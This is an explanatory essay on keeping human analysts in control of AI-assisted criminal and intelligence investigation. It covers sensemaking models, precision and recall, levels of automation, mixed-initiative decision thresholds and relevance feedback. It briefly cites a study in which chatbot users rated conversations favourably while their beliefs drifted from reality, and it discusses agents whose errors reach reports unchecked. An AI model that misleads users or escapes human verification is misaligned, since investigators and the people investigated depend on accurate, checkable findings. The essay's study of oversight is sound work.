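# Keeping analysts in control of AI-assisted investigation: agency, steering and verification

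## How does an analyst investigate, and where does AI enter?

In semi-automated analysis, software does part of the searching, sorting or interpreting, while a person directs it and answers for the conclusions. Police investigators, intelligence analysts and investigative journalists work this way because they have more material than they could read, such as the contents of seized phones, intercepted calls and leaked archives. For decades the software was mostly a search engine or a program for drawing charts. It now includes AI agents, which are language-model systems that plan several steps towards a given goal and use tools to carry them out. Researchers in this field mainly study how analysts can steer the software and verify what it produces.

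In an invented case, police suspect that a city planning officer takes bribes from a developer, and they have seized several phones holding 10,000 messages. Only 200 of the messages matter. Some arrange payments or meetings, some show who knew, and a few point away from a suspect. The other 9,800 are about everyday topics such as children, football and lunch. The police don't know how many messages matter, or which ones. At ten seconds a message, one detective would need about 28 hours to read everything, which is feasible for one case but not for forty.

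### The sensemaking loop

The usual description of such work is the sensemaking model that Peter Pirolli and Stuart Card of the Palo Alto Research Center published in 2005. Sensemaking here means gathering information from a large collection, organising and understanding it, and using it to produce something, such as a briefing or a decision about which laptop to buy. *Assisting People to Become Independent Learners in the Analysis of Intelligence* (Pirolli, 2006) describes the model as two loops. In the foraging loop, the analyst searches for information, filters it, reads it and extracts the useful parts. In the sensemaking loop, the analyst builds and revises a mental model until it fits the evidence as well as possible.

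The detective might search the seized phones for the developer's name and set aside a few hundred promising messages. Pirolli and Card called this first pile the "shoebox". *Visual Thinking Design Patterns* (VTDP), a university guide to visualisation, equates filling it with what data specialists call data wrangling. The detective would then copy the telling passages from the shoebox into an evidence file. *Toward a Deeper Understanding of Data Analysis* lists the later steps as schematizing (for example, arranging the passages in a timeline or chart), building a case, looking for further support, re-evaluating, and presenting the result.

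Analysts don't work in a strict order. They may notice a pattern in the data, such as two people always talking the day before a permit is approved, and form a theory from it. They may also start with a theory, such as that an officer took money in March, and go back to the phones to look for messages about it from that month. A search tool that helps only with the first pass through the material therefore helps with a small part of the job.

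For the research behind the model, Pirolli and Card, with Susan Hutchins of the Naval Postgraduate School, interviewed only ten intelligence analysts, each about an assignment they had worked on. The analysts struggled with time pressure, a heavy mental workload and hard judgements about which information to trust, all under what the researchers called "the pressure not to miss anything". The researchers also warned against generalising from any one kind of analyst, since the work varies so much. Later interviews were consistent with the model, though. In *An analysis of expertise in intelligence analysis*, Hepenstal, Zhang and colleagues questioned six defence analysts who worked on subjects from cyber threats to shipping, and found that they thought in similar ways and did not move in a straight line from question to answer. A new event could restart the whole process at any point.

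Pirolli drew two goals for technology from the interviews. In foraging, tools should help analysts get through more useful material per hour. In sensemaking, they should counter confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence that fits what one already believes. To counter this bias, his group turned to the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, in which the analyst draws a grid of hypotheses against evidence and tries to eliminate hypotheses. Pirolli summarises an earlier experiment with a paper version, in which every participant showed confirmation bias, but those using the grid distorted the evidence less, and non-experts benefited more than experts. When Pirolli's group put the grid on a computer, users considered no more evidence and generated no more hypotheses than they did by hand.

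### Links, events and flows

In the second loop, the analyst is usually trying to build one of three kinds of picture. The *Criminal Intelligence Manual for Analysts* (2011), a training text from the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC), teaches all three as basic techniques.

Link analysis establishes who is connected with whom, or with which company, address or car. The analyst writes the names along the edge of a grid and, in the cell where two names meet, records whether their connection is confirmed or only suspected. Counting the links for each name gives a starting point for a chart, which shows confirmed links as solid lines and suspected ones as dotted lines. Whether a link counts as confirmed depends on a grade made up of a letter for how reliable the source has been and a number for how well the source knows the information. Only links with the top grades get a solid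 line, so the chart shows where there is doubt about a source, as long as whoever draws it follows this rule.

Event analysis puts events in chronological order, so the detective can see that the officer met the developer on Monday and the permit went through on Thursday. Here too, the analyst may include a suspected event if the chart marks it as a hypothesis. Flow analysis follows a commodity, most often money or drugs, from person to person. Analysts typically use it to find out who ends up with the most, which often reveals a hierarchy that the participants would rather hide. UNODC points out that in a drug investigation, the key figures in the money flow often never touch the drugs.

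The analyst uses all three to form a hypothesis, which should cover who, what, how, where, why and when. The analyst then plans what to collect next, tests the hypothesis against it and revises. UNODC accepts wrong first ideas as long as the analyst discovers that they are wrong. It also says that computers make charting easier but the analyst still has to do the same thinking, which was a fair description of the software of 2011.

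### Where software enters today

Much of the software works in the foraging loop. Transcription turns voice messages into text so that a text search can find them. Name recognition marks the people, places and organisations in the text. Search then retrieves messages by keyword or by closeness of meaning. A search by meaning for bribes can turn up "a little something for your trouble". Ranking puts the results most likely to be relevant at the top. *MULTI-CASE* (Fischer, Metz and colleagues, 2024), which describes a prototype investigation system designed for human control, lists the main methods behind UNODC's three tasks as keyword and semantic search, network analysis, filters on details such as location, and the study of communication patterns over time.

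Errors early in this chain carry through to later steps. Suppose the speech-to-text software transcribes the developer's surname as an ordinary word. Name recognition then skips it, a search for the name misses the message, and a summary of the search results leaves the message out. The detective reads a fluent summary with no sign that anything is missing.

Software that writes summaries has already moved towards the second loop, because choosing which facts belong together is part of interpreting them. Research tools go further. *VisPile* (2025) describes a system that combines language models with analysts' old habit of sorting documents into relevant and irrelevant piles before reading them for evidence. It contrasts this with LEVA, an earlier system that generates insights and reports automatically but does not let analysts choose which part of the sensemaking it does. *What to Make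 Sense of in the Era of LLM* (2026) followed Pirolli and Card's loop in applying language models to a dataset about a fictional terrorist attack, to see how the models might assist human experts. The concern in that paper is hallucination. Unlike a keyword search, which returns only existing messages, a language model can supply a detail that appears in none of the documents.

Commercial products now include AI agents that run a whole analysis. Cellebrite, whose tools police use to extract data from phones, sells an agent called Genesis. In a September demonstration, *Finding Answers Faster* (2026), Cellebrite ran Genesis on a corporate case containing phone extractions, call records, documents, audio and video. The agent produced leads and timelines and linked each finding to its source. Cellebrite (2026) then made enhanced agent-based investigation a headline feature of its autumn release.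 Forensic Focus' *Agentic AI For Digital Investigations* (2026), an interview with Cellebrite's Matt Goeckel, presents Genesis as a tool that lets investigators query their evidence and stay within the scope of a warrant, with examiners in control. In all three sources, Cellebrite is describing its own product. They show that such agents are on the market and how buyers are meant to use them, but a demonstration on one case can't establish how often the leads are right.

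Intelligence agencies are moving in the same direction. *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (Collins, 2026) describes changes at the CIA, the National Security Agency and the Defense Intelligence Agency to support rapid adoption. *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) quotes CIA director John Ratcliffe, who rejected waiting for a risk-free approach because, he said, none exists. He may be right, but correcting course requires someone to notice the error, and that is harder when the system doing the work also reports on it.

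*AI and expertise*, by a counterintelligence analyst writing under the pen name Martin, describes intelligence as already a form of delegation. Decision-makers cannot watch, for example, a foreign missile site themselves, so they rely on an intelligence service to observe it and interpret what it finds. An analyst who passes the reading to an AI agent adds a second delegation, and still has to answer to the decision-maker for both.

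The second delegation can also weaken the skill that makes the first one worthwhile. Hepenstal and colleagues consider what would happen if software extracted the names from incoming reports and filled a database, so that analysts no longer read the reports. This would save time, but analysts learn what normal looks like by reading reports, most of them dull, and without that baseline they would be slower to notice the unusual. The researchers infer this from six interviews and did not measure any such loss. The argument is still plausible enough that designers should have an answer to it.

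### Precision, recall and the two kinds of error

The detective searches the 10,000 messages and gets 100 results. After reading them, the detective finds that 60 matter and 40 do not.

| | Matter | Do not matter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returned by the search | 60 | 40 (false matches) | 100 |
| Not returned | 140 (misses) | 9,760 | 9,900 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Precision is the share of retrieved items that are relevant, here 60 out of 100, or 60%. Recall is the share of all relevant items that the search has retrieved, here 60 out of 200, or 30%. This search is excellent compared with picking 100 messages at random, which would find about two relevant ones, but poor for finding all the evidence, since it missed 70% of it.

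Accuracy, the share of messages the system classifies correctly, is nearly useless here. The search classifies 9,820 of 10,000 messages correctly, or 98.2%, but a system that returned nothing would score 98% because almost everything on a phone is irrelevant. A vendor could therefore advertise high accuracy for a system that finds few or no relevant messages.

Raising one measure usually lowers the other. If the detective loosens the search and it returns 1,000 messages, 180 of them relevant, recall rises to 90% but precision falls to 18%. Returning all 10,000 guarantees perfect recall, but precision drops to 2% and the detective has every message to read again. The detective can work out the first search's precision by reading its 100 results. Recall is harder to work out because it also depends on the 140 relevant messages the search missed, and nothing on the screen shows how many there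 are.

A detective who recognises a false match loses ten seconds. If the detective misses it, a message from a man who shares the developer's surname enters the evidence file, his name goes into the link chart, and he may face questioning, surveillance or a dawn raid over a joke about envelopes. Correct matches also expose people who merely wrote to a suspect. Kishtwari (2026), in *Revealed*, describes an activist, identified as Lena, whose devices Greater Manchester Police seized in 2025. Six months later the police told her they would take no further action. Her Signal conversations, long deleted from the app, then appeared in the evidence file of another activist and his co-defendant. Her account involves phone extraction, not AI, but it shows that messages seized from one person can end up in someone else's case, and software that reads everything makes that easier.

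A miss harms the people the investigation was meant to protect, such as the next victim or, in the bribery case, the tenants of a building that should never have had a permit. It can equally harm the accused. The planning officer may turn down the money in one of the 140 missed messages, and a detective who searches only for signs of guilt is especially likely to miss it.

Whether a false match or a missed one is worse depends on the stage of the investigation. Early in the loop, it makes sense to accept many false matches in order to miss fewer real ones, because the detective will read the results and throw most of them out. In the final report, even one false match may be too many. This approach assumes that a person reads the results before they reach the report. When an agent goes from search to report on its own, a false match that a detective would have thrown out in ten seconds can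 end up in the report as a finding.

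## What does it mean for an analyst to keep agency?

Agency here means a person's capacity to decide how an analysis proceeds and to change its outcome on purpose. A police force could require a detective to sign every report that an AI agent writes, but the detective might have chosen none of the searches, hypotheses or names in it. This final approval gives the detective a little power over the outcome but none over how the analysis proceeds.

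Researchers define agency in different ways, so a design can meet one definition and fail another. Holter and El-Assady (2024), in *Deconstructing Human-AI Collaboration*, define it by who decides how to proceed and bears responsibility for the decisions. *Exploring Collaboration Patterns and Strategies in Human-AI Co-creation* (2025), a literature review, uses "agency" for forming an intention and "control" for the means of carrying it out. By this definition, a detective who decides to trace the money but leaves the searching to software has agency but little control. Ugaya Mazza, Morita and Wallace, in *The Shape of Agency*, define agency as a perceived ability to act and to shape outcomes, so it depends partly on how the work feels.

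### How much to automate, and at which stage

The oldest account is a ten-level scale that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew up in 1978 in work on undersea robots. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At level 3 it narrows the choice to a few options, at level 5 it carries out its own suggestion if the person approves, and at level 7 it acts and then informs the person. At level 10 it acts and ignores the person.

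*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) applies the levels separately to four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do and doing it, so one system can be at a different level for each. The designer chooses the levels by considering how the automation affects human performance, how reliable it is and how serious the consequences of a wrong decision would be. In the bribery case, software might transcribe and index all 10,000 messages without asking anyone, suggest a few possible links between people, and have no part in deciding whom to question.

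This is useful because a designer who has to give a level for each function can't just make a general promise that examiners stay in control. But the functions depend on each other. The detective's first search missed 140 of the 200 relevant messages. A detective who then makes every decision without advice from a machine is at level 1 for deciding, but has only the 30% of the evidence that the software found.

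It is also unclear how well the levels predict what people do. In a reply to David Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agree that such models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. The levels are probably safer for describing a system than for predicting how its users will perform.

### Can control and automation rise together?

Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, puts human control and automation on separate scales, whereas each step up the ladder gives the machine more control and the person less. An airbag is highly automated and gives its user no control, because there is no time for any. A piano gives its player full control and automates nothing. Shneiderman rates a camera high on both, since it does a lot automatically and the photographer still gets the picture they wanted. He wants designers to aim for that combination, especially in complex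 tasks that nobody understands well.

He also warns against too much automation and too much human control. The designers of the Boeing 737 MAX believed its automatic flight-control system could not fail, so they left it out of the manual and nobody trained the pilots to override it. Too much human control lets a drunk driver start a car, which a breath-test lock on the ignition would prevent.

Shneiderman treats the 2000 model as another step towards full automation, which seems unfair because the paper is about deciding how far to automate. His criticism of the habit of thought is stronger, and he admits that his own textbook repeated that habit. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) still presents separating the two scales as his key insight.

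The evidence that good design can combine high automation with high human control is mostly well-chosen examples. *Do It For Me vs. Do It With Me* (2025) allows a rough test. Participants used one assistant that completed a whole task automatically and another that guided them through it. Of 20 participants, 18 felt more in control with the guided assistant in a spreadsheet program, and 16 did in the design program Figma. One said the automatic assistant seemed to have "a mind of its own". More automation came with less felt control, as the ladder of automation levels would predict. Shneiderman can answer that he claims only that good design can achieve both, which one fully automatic assistant can't refute. Still, designers can't assume that users will keep the same level of control when automation increases.

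The camera example also makes the problem look easier than it is. Most photographers are glad to leave focus and exposure to the camera, but an investigation agent automates the judgement of which messages matter, and the detective has to answer for that judgement. Whether an analyst keeps control depends on which decisions the software takes over, and the four functions are more useful for answering that question than Shneiderman's two scales.

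In *Beyond Visual Analytics*, Wenskovitch, Fallon and colleagues describe the machine as a teammate, a description Shneiderman rejects, and argue that analysts must give up some control to it. They expect analysts to move between four roles: explorers who don't yet know what to look for, investigators with specific questions, teachers who correct the model, and judges who assess its conclusions. They also acknowledge that people who feel they have lost agency monitor the machine less well and struggle to step in when it fails. One of their remedies is to tell the analyst what the machine will do next. The evidence for this remedy comes largely from laboratory experiments on how people experience their own movements, which is very different from reading the contents of seized phones. A preview may restore only the feeling of agency unless the analyst can also use it to stop the machine.

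### Who decides, who learns, and who interprets

Holter and El-Assady draw on the research literature and nine interviews with doctoral and postdoctoral researchers to describe a system under three headings. Agency covers who may make decisions, and whether designers fix that in advance or the person and the machine settle it as they work. In a semi-autonomous car, for example, a fixed rule might have the human drive in the city and the machine take over on the motorway. Interaction covers what passes between the two, including how strongly the machine guides the person. It can highlight some options, rank them or recommend just one. Adaptation covers who learns from the exchange and what they learn.

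Adaptation is the most useful addition, because a system that learns can change the analysis without anyone deciding to change it. Suppose the detective skips every message about football, and the software, which learns from clicks, moves such messages down the list. If the officer and the developer arrange payments by talking about match tickets, the detective has unknowingly made the evidence harder to find. The software still only ranks messages, so its level of automation has not changed.

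The model treats humans and machines symmetrically, reserving no property for either by definition. Interviewees with a background in machine learning pressed for this because they did not see humans as inherently superior. The symmetry makes systems easier to compare, but an account for investigators needs to reflect that a court can question the detective but not the software.

Ugaya Mazza and colleagues study agency from the user's side. They interviewed five health researchers who analyse interviews and other texts for their meaning, work that resembles an intelligence analyst's. Their framework, taken from the media scholar Eichner, has four parts: seeing one's actions take effect, choosing within clear limits, anticipating what comes next, and finding one's way around. Some of the researchers were happy for software to count words or suggest charts, but wanted to do the interpretation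 themselves. Two resisted delegating anything, and one feared she would "become obsolete".

Five people from one university can't establish what analysts in general want, and people who fear losing their jobs have a reason to dislike a tool even if it works well. But the five distinguished mechanical operations from interpretation, and analysis, one of the four functions, includes both. It covers counting how often the officer mentions the developer as well as deciding what "a little something" means, so a designer who sets a single level of automation for analysis will get one of them wrong.

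### Feeling in control and being in control

Perceived control is how much control users say they have, usually in a questionnaire. Effective control is how much their interventions move the result towards what they want, as measured on the result itself.

Suppose the man who only shares the developer's surname has 12 messages in the evidence file, and the detective tells the agent to leave him out. A researcher can measure perceived control by asking the detective afterwards how much control they had. To measure effective control, the researcher counts how many of the man's messages are still in the file and compares this with a run in which the detective gave no instruction. If both files contain all 12 messages, the instruction had no effect, even if the detective rated their control highly.

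Users' sense of control can differ from their actual control. *Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI* (2026) cites earlier research in which controls that had no effect on a system's behaviour still made users feel more in control. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) describes a study of a tool that recommends academic citations. Users who could adjust how the tool weighted its criteria rated the same recommendations as more relevant. Participants in *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (2026) felt more in control of a spreadsheet agent because of features they almost never used.

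People may also prefer a system that makes them feel less in control. In *From Semantic Editing Intentions to Persistent Parametric Controls for AI-Assisted Image Editing* (2026), 11 of 12 participants preferred a version in which AI proposed a set of image adjustments, although they reported significantly less control with it. They could change or reject any proposal but had little influence over how the AI arrived at it. The paper therefore distinguishes control over execution from control over framing, and both from authorship. Similarly, a detective whose agent offers three hypotheses, each with settings to adjust, has control over execution but can't use those settings to reach a fourth hypothesis, even if it is the correct one.

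Questionnaires blur these differences because people who give the same score may mean different things by agency. When *Shaping AI's Beliefs Before It Generates* (2026) asked users of a creative tool to define their sense of agency, six mentioned control over the process, four control over decisions and three ownership of the result.

Perceived control still has some value. People abandon systems they have seen make mistakes, even when using them would improve their results, and *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback* notes that a small amount of control makes people less likely to abandon them. But users who notice that their feedback changes nothing can end up more frustrated than if they had no control at all.

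Satisfaction is no better as a substitute. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) found that chatbot users' satisfaction exceeded their felt control by 0.72 standard deviations, a fairly large gap. It recommends that corrections be visible as they happen and have predictable, lasting effects. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites a study of real conversations with the chatbot Claude in which users gave favourable ratings even when their beliefs or actions had drifted away from reality.

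An analyst can have full control of an agent and still get a wrong answer. If an agent follows the detective's instruction to collect signs of guilt, it will leave out the message in which the officer turns the money down, and the detective will reach the wrong conclusion. Analysts therefore need verification as well as steering: finding out what an output means, whether it is correct and what assumptions it depends on.

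### Are there stages that nobody should delegate?

Under the accounts so far, a designer could hand more of the work to the software as it improves. Lehle and Kaesmayr (2026), in *To Boldly Go Where AI Must Not Go Alone*, argue that some stages should stay with a person however good the software becomes. They start from the well-known problem that people watch a machine less closely the more reliable it is, which weakens any safeguard that relies on their vigilance.

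They call these stages non-delegable junctures. A stage qualifies if the standard for doing it well is itself an expression of human authority. A machine that took over such a stage would remove what made it valid, however good its output. They apply this test to qualitative content analysis, in which researchers sort passages of text into categories, and find three such stages. A person must decide which background knowledge counts as authoritative, settle the categories, and discuss the finished categories with colleagues or with people from the field under study. An AI agent may propose categories, but a person accepts, changes or rejects them.

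The software won't start the next step until it has a record of the human decision. The agents can read the agreed categories but can't alter them. One agent helps develop the categories and a different one applies them, and each step leaves a record of who or what did it.

Lehle and Kaesmayr do not test the design empirically, and they say each field has to identify its own stages. In a police investigation, plausible candidates are deciding what counts as a bribe, which hypotheses to pursue and whether to treat someone as a suspect. But whether two names belong to the same person has a true answer that doesn't depend on anyone's authority, so their criterion gives no reason to keep that question from a machine.

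Requiring a detective to make a decision does not ensure that they think about it. A tired detective can accept forty categories in a minute, and Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying attention to what they approve. The design therefore still depends on the detective's vigilance, but only at a few known points rather than all day. That is an improvement if the detective has enough time at each point.

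A sceptic could also call the argument circular and say that if a machine's categories uncovered more bribery, perhaps the standard should change. That is a fair challenge for academic research, but it is weaker for police work. The force has to explain to a particular defendant why it counted a message as evidence, and the categories' success in other cases does little to explain that.

### When may the machine act first?

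In a mixed-initiative arrangement, either the person or the system may take the next step. The idea predates the public debate that made it prominent. In that debate, held in 1997, Shneiderman argued for interfaces that users control directly, and Pattie Maes argued for software agents that learn what users want and act for them (Dhanoa, Wolter and colleagues, 2025, *Agentic Visualization*). Two years later, Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* proposed combining the two approaches, with a rule for when the software should act.

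His test system, LookOut, read a user's email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. Depending on that probability, it did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment. It chose the option with the highest expected value, calculated by weighting the value of each possible outcome by its probability.

The same arithmetic works for a question of fact. One seized phone has a contact called "M. Harris" and another has "Mike H.". If they are one man, merging them puts all his messages in one place. If they are two, a merge attributes one man's messages to the other. Suppose a correct merge is worth 1, a wrong merge 0, wrongly leaving them apart 0.4 and rightly leaving them apart 1. With *p* as the probability that they are the same man, the expected values are:

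- merging: *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*
- leaving apart: *p* × 0.4 + (1 − *p*) × 1 = 1 − 0.6*p*

Merging the names and leaving them apart have equal expected utility when *p* = 1 − 0.6*p*, which gives *p* = 1/1.6 = 0.625. The system should merge the names above that probability and leave them apart below it. In general, the threshold is the loss from a wrong merge (here 1) divided by the sum of that loss and the loss from a missed merge (here 0.6).

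Now suppose the system can also ask the detective, and that asking is worth 0.8 whether or not the names belong to one man. It is worth less than 1 because it interrupts the detective, who may also answer wrongly. Leaving the names apart is better than asking when 1 − 0.6*p* is more than 0.8, that is, when *p* is below one third. Merging them is better than asking when *p* is above 0.8. The system should ask when *p* is between one third and 0.8.

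A value of 0 for a wrong merge is far too generous if it could send the police to an innocent man's door. Let it be worth −3. The expected value of merging becomes *p* − 3(1 − *p*), or 4*p* − 3, which exceeds 0.8 only when *p* is above 0.95. The lower threshold stays at one third, because it doesn't involve merging, so the extra caution takes the form of more questions. (Horvitz's values run from 0 to 1. Rescaling these to fit that range would leave the thresholds unchanged.) Other changes move the thresholds in other ways:

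| Situation | Leave apart | Ask | Merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original values | below 0.33 | 0.33 to 0.80 | above 0.80 |
| A wrong merge harms an innocent man (−3) | below 0.33 | 0.33 to 0.95 | above 0.95 |
| A missed merge hides important evidence (0.1) | below 0.22 | 0.22 to 0.80 | above 0.80 |
| A wrong merge is clearly marked and easy to undo (0.5) | below 0.33 | 0.33 to 0.60 | above 0.60 |
| The detective is busy, so asking is worth only 0.6 | below 0.625 | never | above 0.625 |

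The system can also do less when it is unsure. When LookOut couldn't identify the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the right week and left the rest to the user. Here, the system could keep the two names' messages separate and connect the names with a dotted line, which the UN manual uses for a suspected link.

The rule depends on accurate probabilities, and even with them, merging 100 pairs at a probability of 0.96 will produce about four wrong merges. A force that finds this unacceptable could raise the threshold to 0.99, which amounts to valuing a wrong merge at −19. If the software is overconfident and only 80% of the 100 pairs are the same person, 20 of the merges will be wrong. A LookOut user could see at once that the calendar had opened for no reason, but a detective may never find out that the records merged under Harris belong to two different men.

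Somebody also has to choose the values. LookOut let users enter their own or set the two thresholds directly. A similar setting would give a detective effective control, since one choice would govern hundreds of merges. But Horvitz's rule maximises value for the user, and the innocent man is not a user. A detective under pressure to close the case might give little weight to his trouble. It would make more sense for the force to set a minimum threshold for merging and let detectives raise it.

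Answering questions takes the detective's time, and the rule misses how that time adds up if it treats each decision separately. At two minutes each, 300 doubtful pairs would take ten hours, and the answers would probably get worse. The value of a question should therefore fall as questions pile up. If it falls too far, however, the system stops asking and starts merging at a probability of 0.625, as the table shows. When the calculation includes the innocent man's −3, a question worth only 0.6 is still the best choice at probabilities between about 0.67 and 0.90.

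The rule is harder to apply to today's agents. LookOut had one main decision, but an agent that runs an investigation chooses among many actions, and nobody can assign values to all their outcomes in advance. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), which applies Horvitz's principles to general-purpose agents, similarly notes that these agents have a broader range of possible actions, which are harder to anticipate. It also cites research suggesting that people feel more in control when they hand over a task themselves, and may resist when the system takes it. A designer can account for this by assigning a lower value to actions the user didn't ask for.

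Permission to look is also separate from permission to act. A detective may want an agent that reads every message but doesn't merge anything. *Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI* discusses two systems that let users adjust how often the AI steps in, but neither lets them set what it may perceive separately from how much it may do. There is little research on whether users think of these as different limits.

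### How existing systems divide the work

*A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (Monadjemi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) examined 36 systems from two decades of research. All were tools for analysing data through interactive charts and similar displays, and all were presented as mixed-initiative. In 19 of them, the machine recommended actions. People set limits on acceptable solutions in 18 and adjusted the machine's recommendations in 14. The reviewers found no system in which the machine explicitly set the goal.

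The reviewed systems used only five of the ten levels of automation. About half offered the analyst a few options, and the most automated ones acted and then informed the analyst. Newer systems weren't always more automated. The charting tool Voyager chose every detail of a chart, but its successor, Voyager 2, left some to the user. The reviewers attributed the limited automation partly to a preference for human control and partly to the lack of capable AI when researchers built these tools.

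Designers had applied Horvitz's principles selectively. Nineteen systems let users refine results efficiently, and 16 added significant value through automation. These counts involve some judgement, since the reviewers agreed less about Horvitz's principles than about anything else they coded. The reviewers expect other principles, such as limiting the damage from bad guesses and letting users stop the machine directly, to matter more as machines take on more of the work.

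The largest gap is in the evidence that sharing the work helps. Many of the systems were built on the assumption that a person and a machine together do better than either alone, but only 8 of the 36 papers compared the combination with a person or a machine working alone. The most common evaluation method, used in 17 papers, was interviewing potential users, which can reveal perceived control but not effective control. Sixteen papers justified the combination as faster than a person alone, but none justified it as faster than the machine alone. The reviewers expect that as AI improves, researchers will have to show that adding a person improves on the machine's own result, which very few of these studies tried to do.

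## How does a search system learn from relevance judgements?

After reading the first 100 results, the detective knows that 60 are relevant and 40 are not. The search missed another 140 relevant messages, which these judgements can help find. In relevance feedback, the user marks results as relevant or not, and the system uses those judgements to revise the search.

Zhang, in *Relevance Feedback and Query Expansion*, explains relevance feedback to students as a loop. The user enters a short, simple query, and the system returns a first set of results. The user marks some of them for relevance, and the system uses the marks to form a better query and search again. This repeats until the user has what they need or gives up.

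People need the loop because they often can't think of the right words. Beigy (2025), in *Relevance feedback and query expansion*, points out that a search for "aircraft" misses documents about an "airplane", that "Apple" has more than one meaning, and that searchers may not share the vocabulary of the documents. The problem is worse in a bribery case, where the suspects may avoid the obvious words. The detective can't search for a code word they have never seen, but may well recognise a suspicious message when they read it.

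### From marks to a new query

In the classic method, the system represents each message as a vector, a list of numerical weights, one for each term in the collection. A term gets a high weight if it appears often in that message but in few others. In the lecture slides *Introduction to Information Retrieval*, the weight is the product of two logarithms. The first grows with the term's count in the message, and the second is the logarithm of the total number of messages divided by the number containing the term. In base 10, the second is 3 for a term found in 10 of the 10,000 messages, 0.3 for a term in half of them and 0 for a term in all of them. The query is also a vector, and the system ranks messages by how closely their vectors match its direction.

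Rocchio's formula, which the SMART search system made popular around 1970, moves the query towards the relevant messages and away from the irrelevant ones:

new query = *α* × original query + *β* × mean relevant message − *γ* × mean irrelevant message

The three weights set how much the original query counts relative to the relevance judgements. Stanford NLP's *The Rocchio (1971) algorithm* gives 1, 0.75 and 0.15 as reasonable values.

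In a simplified example, a collection has only three terms, "cash", "hotel" and "football". The detective searches for "cash", so the query vector is (1, 0, 0). The average vector is (0.8, 0.6, 0) for the messages marked relevant and (0.6, 0, 0.8) for those marked irrelevant.

| Term | Original query × 1 | Plus mean relevant × 0.75 | Minus mean irrelevant × 0.15 | New query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
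| cash | 1 | 0.60 | 0.09 | 1.51 |
| hotel | 0 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.45 |
| football | 0 | 0 | 0.12 | −0.12, set to 0 |

The new query is (1.51, 0.45, 0), because the method replaces negative weights with zero. The system ranks the unread messages again using this query. Each score below is the cosine of the angle between the message and the query, so a message pointing in the same direction as the query would score 1.

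| Unread message | Vector | Score with old query | Score with new query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash and a hotel | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Cash and football | (0.6, 0, 0.8) | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| A hotel only | (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.29 |

The detective has taught the system, without typing anything, that hotels matter in this case. The new query can rank a message that mentions a hotel but no cash, which the old query could not find. The system has learned much less about football. If the weight of −0.12 had been left in, the message about cash and football would have dropped to 0.51 instead of 0.58. The slightly higher score helps the detective if the officer and the developer disguise payments as talk about match tickets.

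Positive marks are much more valuable than negative ones, as Stanford NLP explains, so most systems give them more influence. Many accept only positive marks, which amounts to setting *γ* to 0. Another variant uses a single negative example, the highest-ranked irrelevant document. Some studies favour it, but comparisons between variants are mostly inconclusive. Relevance feedback helps recall more than precision, partly because it adds terms to the query and partly because people who need high recall, such as a detective with 140 messages still to find, are willing to spend time marking results.

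### Choosing which terms to add

The 60 relevant messages might contain 500 different words, most of which have nothing to do with bribery. Systems therefore rank the words and add only the best to the query. In *A Systematic Study of Pseudo-Relevance Feedback with LLMs* (Jedidi, 2026), the software first discards terms that are common throughout the collection. It then ranks the rest by a measure of importance, such as their total frequency across the relevant documents, and keeps at most 128.

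The first step matters because frequency alone is misleading. In the bribery case, "tomorrow" might appear in 18 of the 60 relevant messages (30%) and "envelope" in only 12. But if 30% of all the messages contain "tomorrow", it is no more common in the relevant ones than in the rest. "Envelope" is the better clue if it hardly appears in the other messages. A system can also show the ranked list to the detective and let them edit it, and researchers have tested whether that helps.

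Pseudo-relevance feedback works without the detective's marks. The system runs the query, treats the top few results as relevant, adds terms from them to the query and searches again before showing any results. This takes no effort from the detective, and it works well if the top results are good. But suppose the top results for "cash" come from the officer's football team, whose members are collecting money for a pitch. The system adds "pitch" and "Saturday" to the query, and the next ranking contains even more about football, although nobody marked football as relevant.

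### Feedback on images and video

Photographs and video have no words to count, so the system has to describe them in another way. It also usually replaces Rocchio's formula with a classifier, a small model that learns to separate relevant items from irrelevant ones.

*Revisiting Human-in-the-Loop Object Retrieval with Pre-Trained Vision Transformers* (Zaher, Buisson and Joly, 2026) describes a current system that learns from relevance judgements. A neural network turns every image into a list of numbers. The user supplies an example of what they want, and the system adds a few random images as negative examples, assuming that random images from a large, varied collection will be irrelevant. It then trains a linear support vector machine, a classifier that draws a flat boundary between the two groups with as wide a gap as possible. The classifier scores the whole collection, the user marks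 ten more images as relevant or irrelevant, and the system retrains the classifier with those judgements included.

The difficulty is learning from judgements quickly enough for someone who is waiting. *Exquisitor* (Jónsson, Þorleiksdóttir and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that could complete each round on a collection of 99.2 million Flickr images in about 0.29 seconds, using one processor core. Storing the full description of every image, with 1,000 visual concepts and 100 topics from its text, would have taken about 880 gigabytes. Keeping only each image's six most distinctive features of each kind reduced that to about 4.8 gigabytes.

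Exquisitor also avoids scoring most of the collection. It sorts the images twice, once by visual content and once by text, each time into nearly a million clusters averaging 100 images. In each round, the classifier picks the 256 most promising clusters of each kind and scores only their images. An earlier system, Blackthorn, scored every image and took about four times as long with 16 times as many cores. Exquisitor's results were also significantly more precise, because it gave more weight to images that matched on both picture and text. Still, a relevant image can't appear in a round unless the classifier picks a cluster containing it.

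Jónsson and colleagues ran the test with 50 simulated users, each looking for pictures taken within 1,000 kilometres of a particular city. Each user started with 100 relevant images, whereas a detective looking for one car in seized footage may have only one picture of it. The experiment therefore shows that the loop can be fast, but not how well it works for an investigator at the start of a case.

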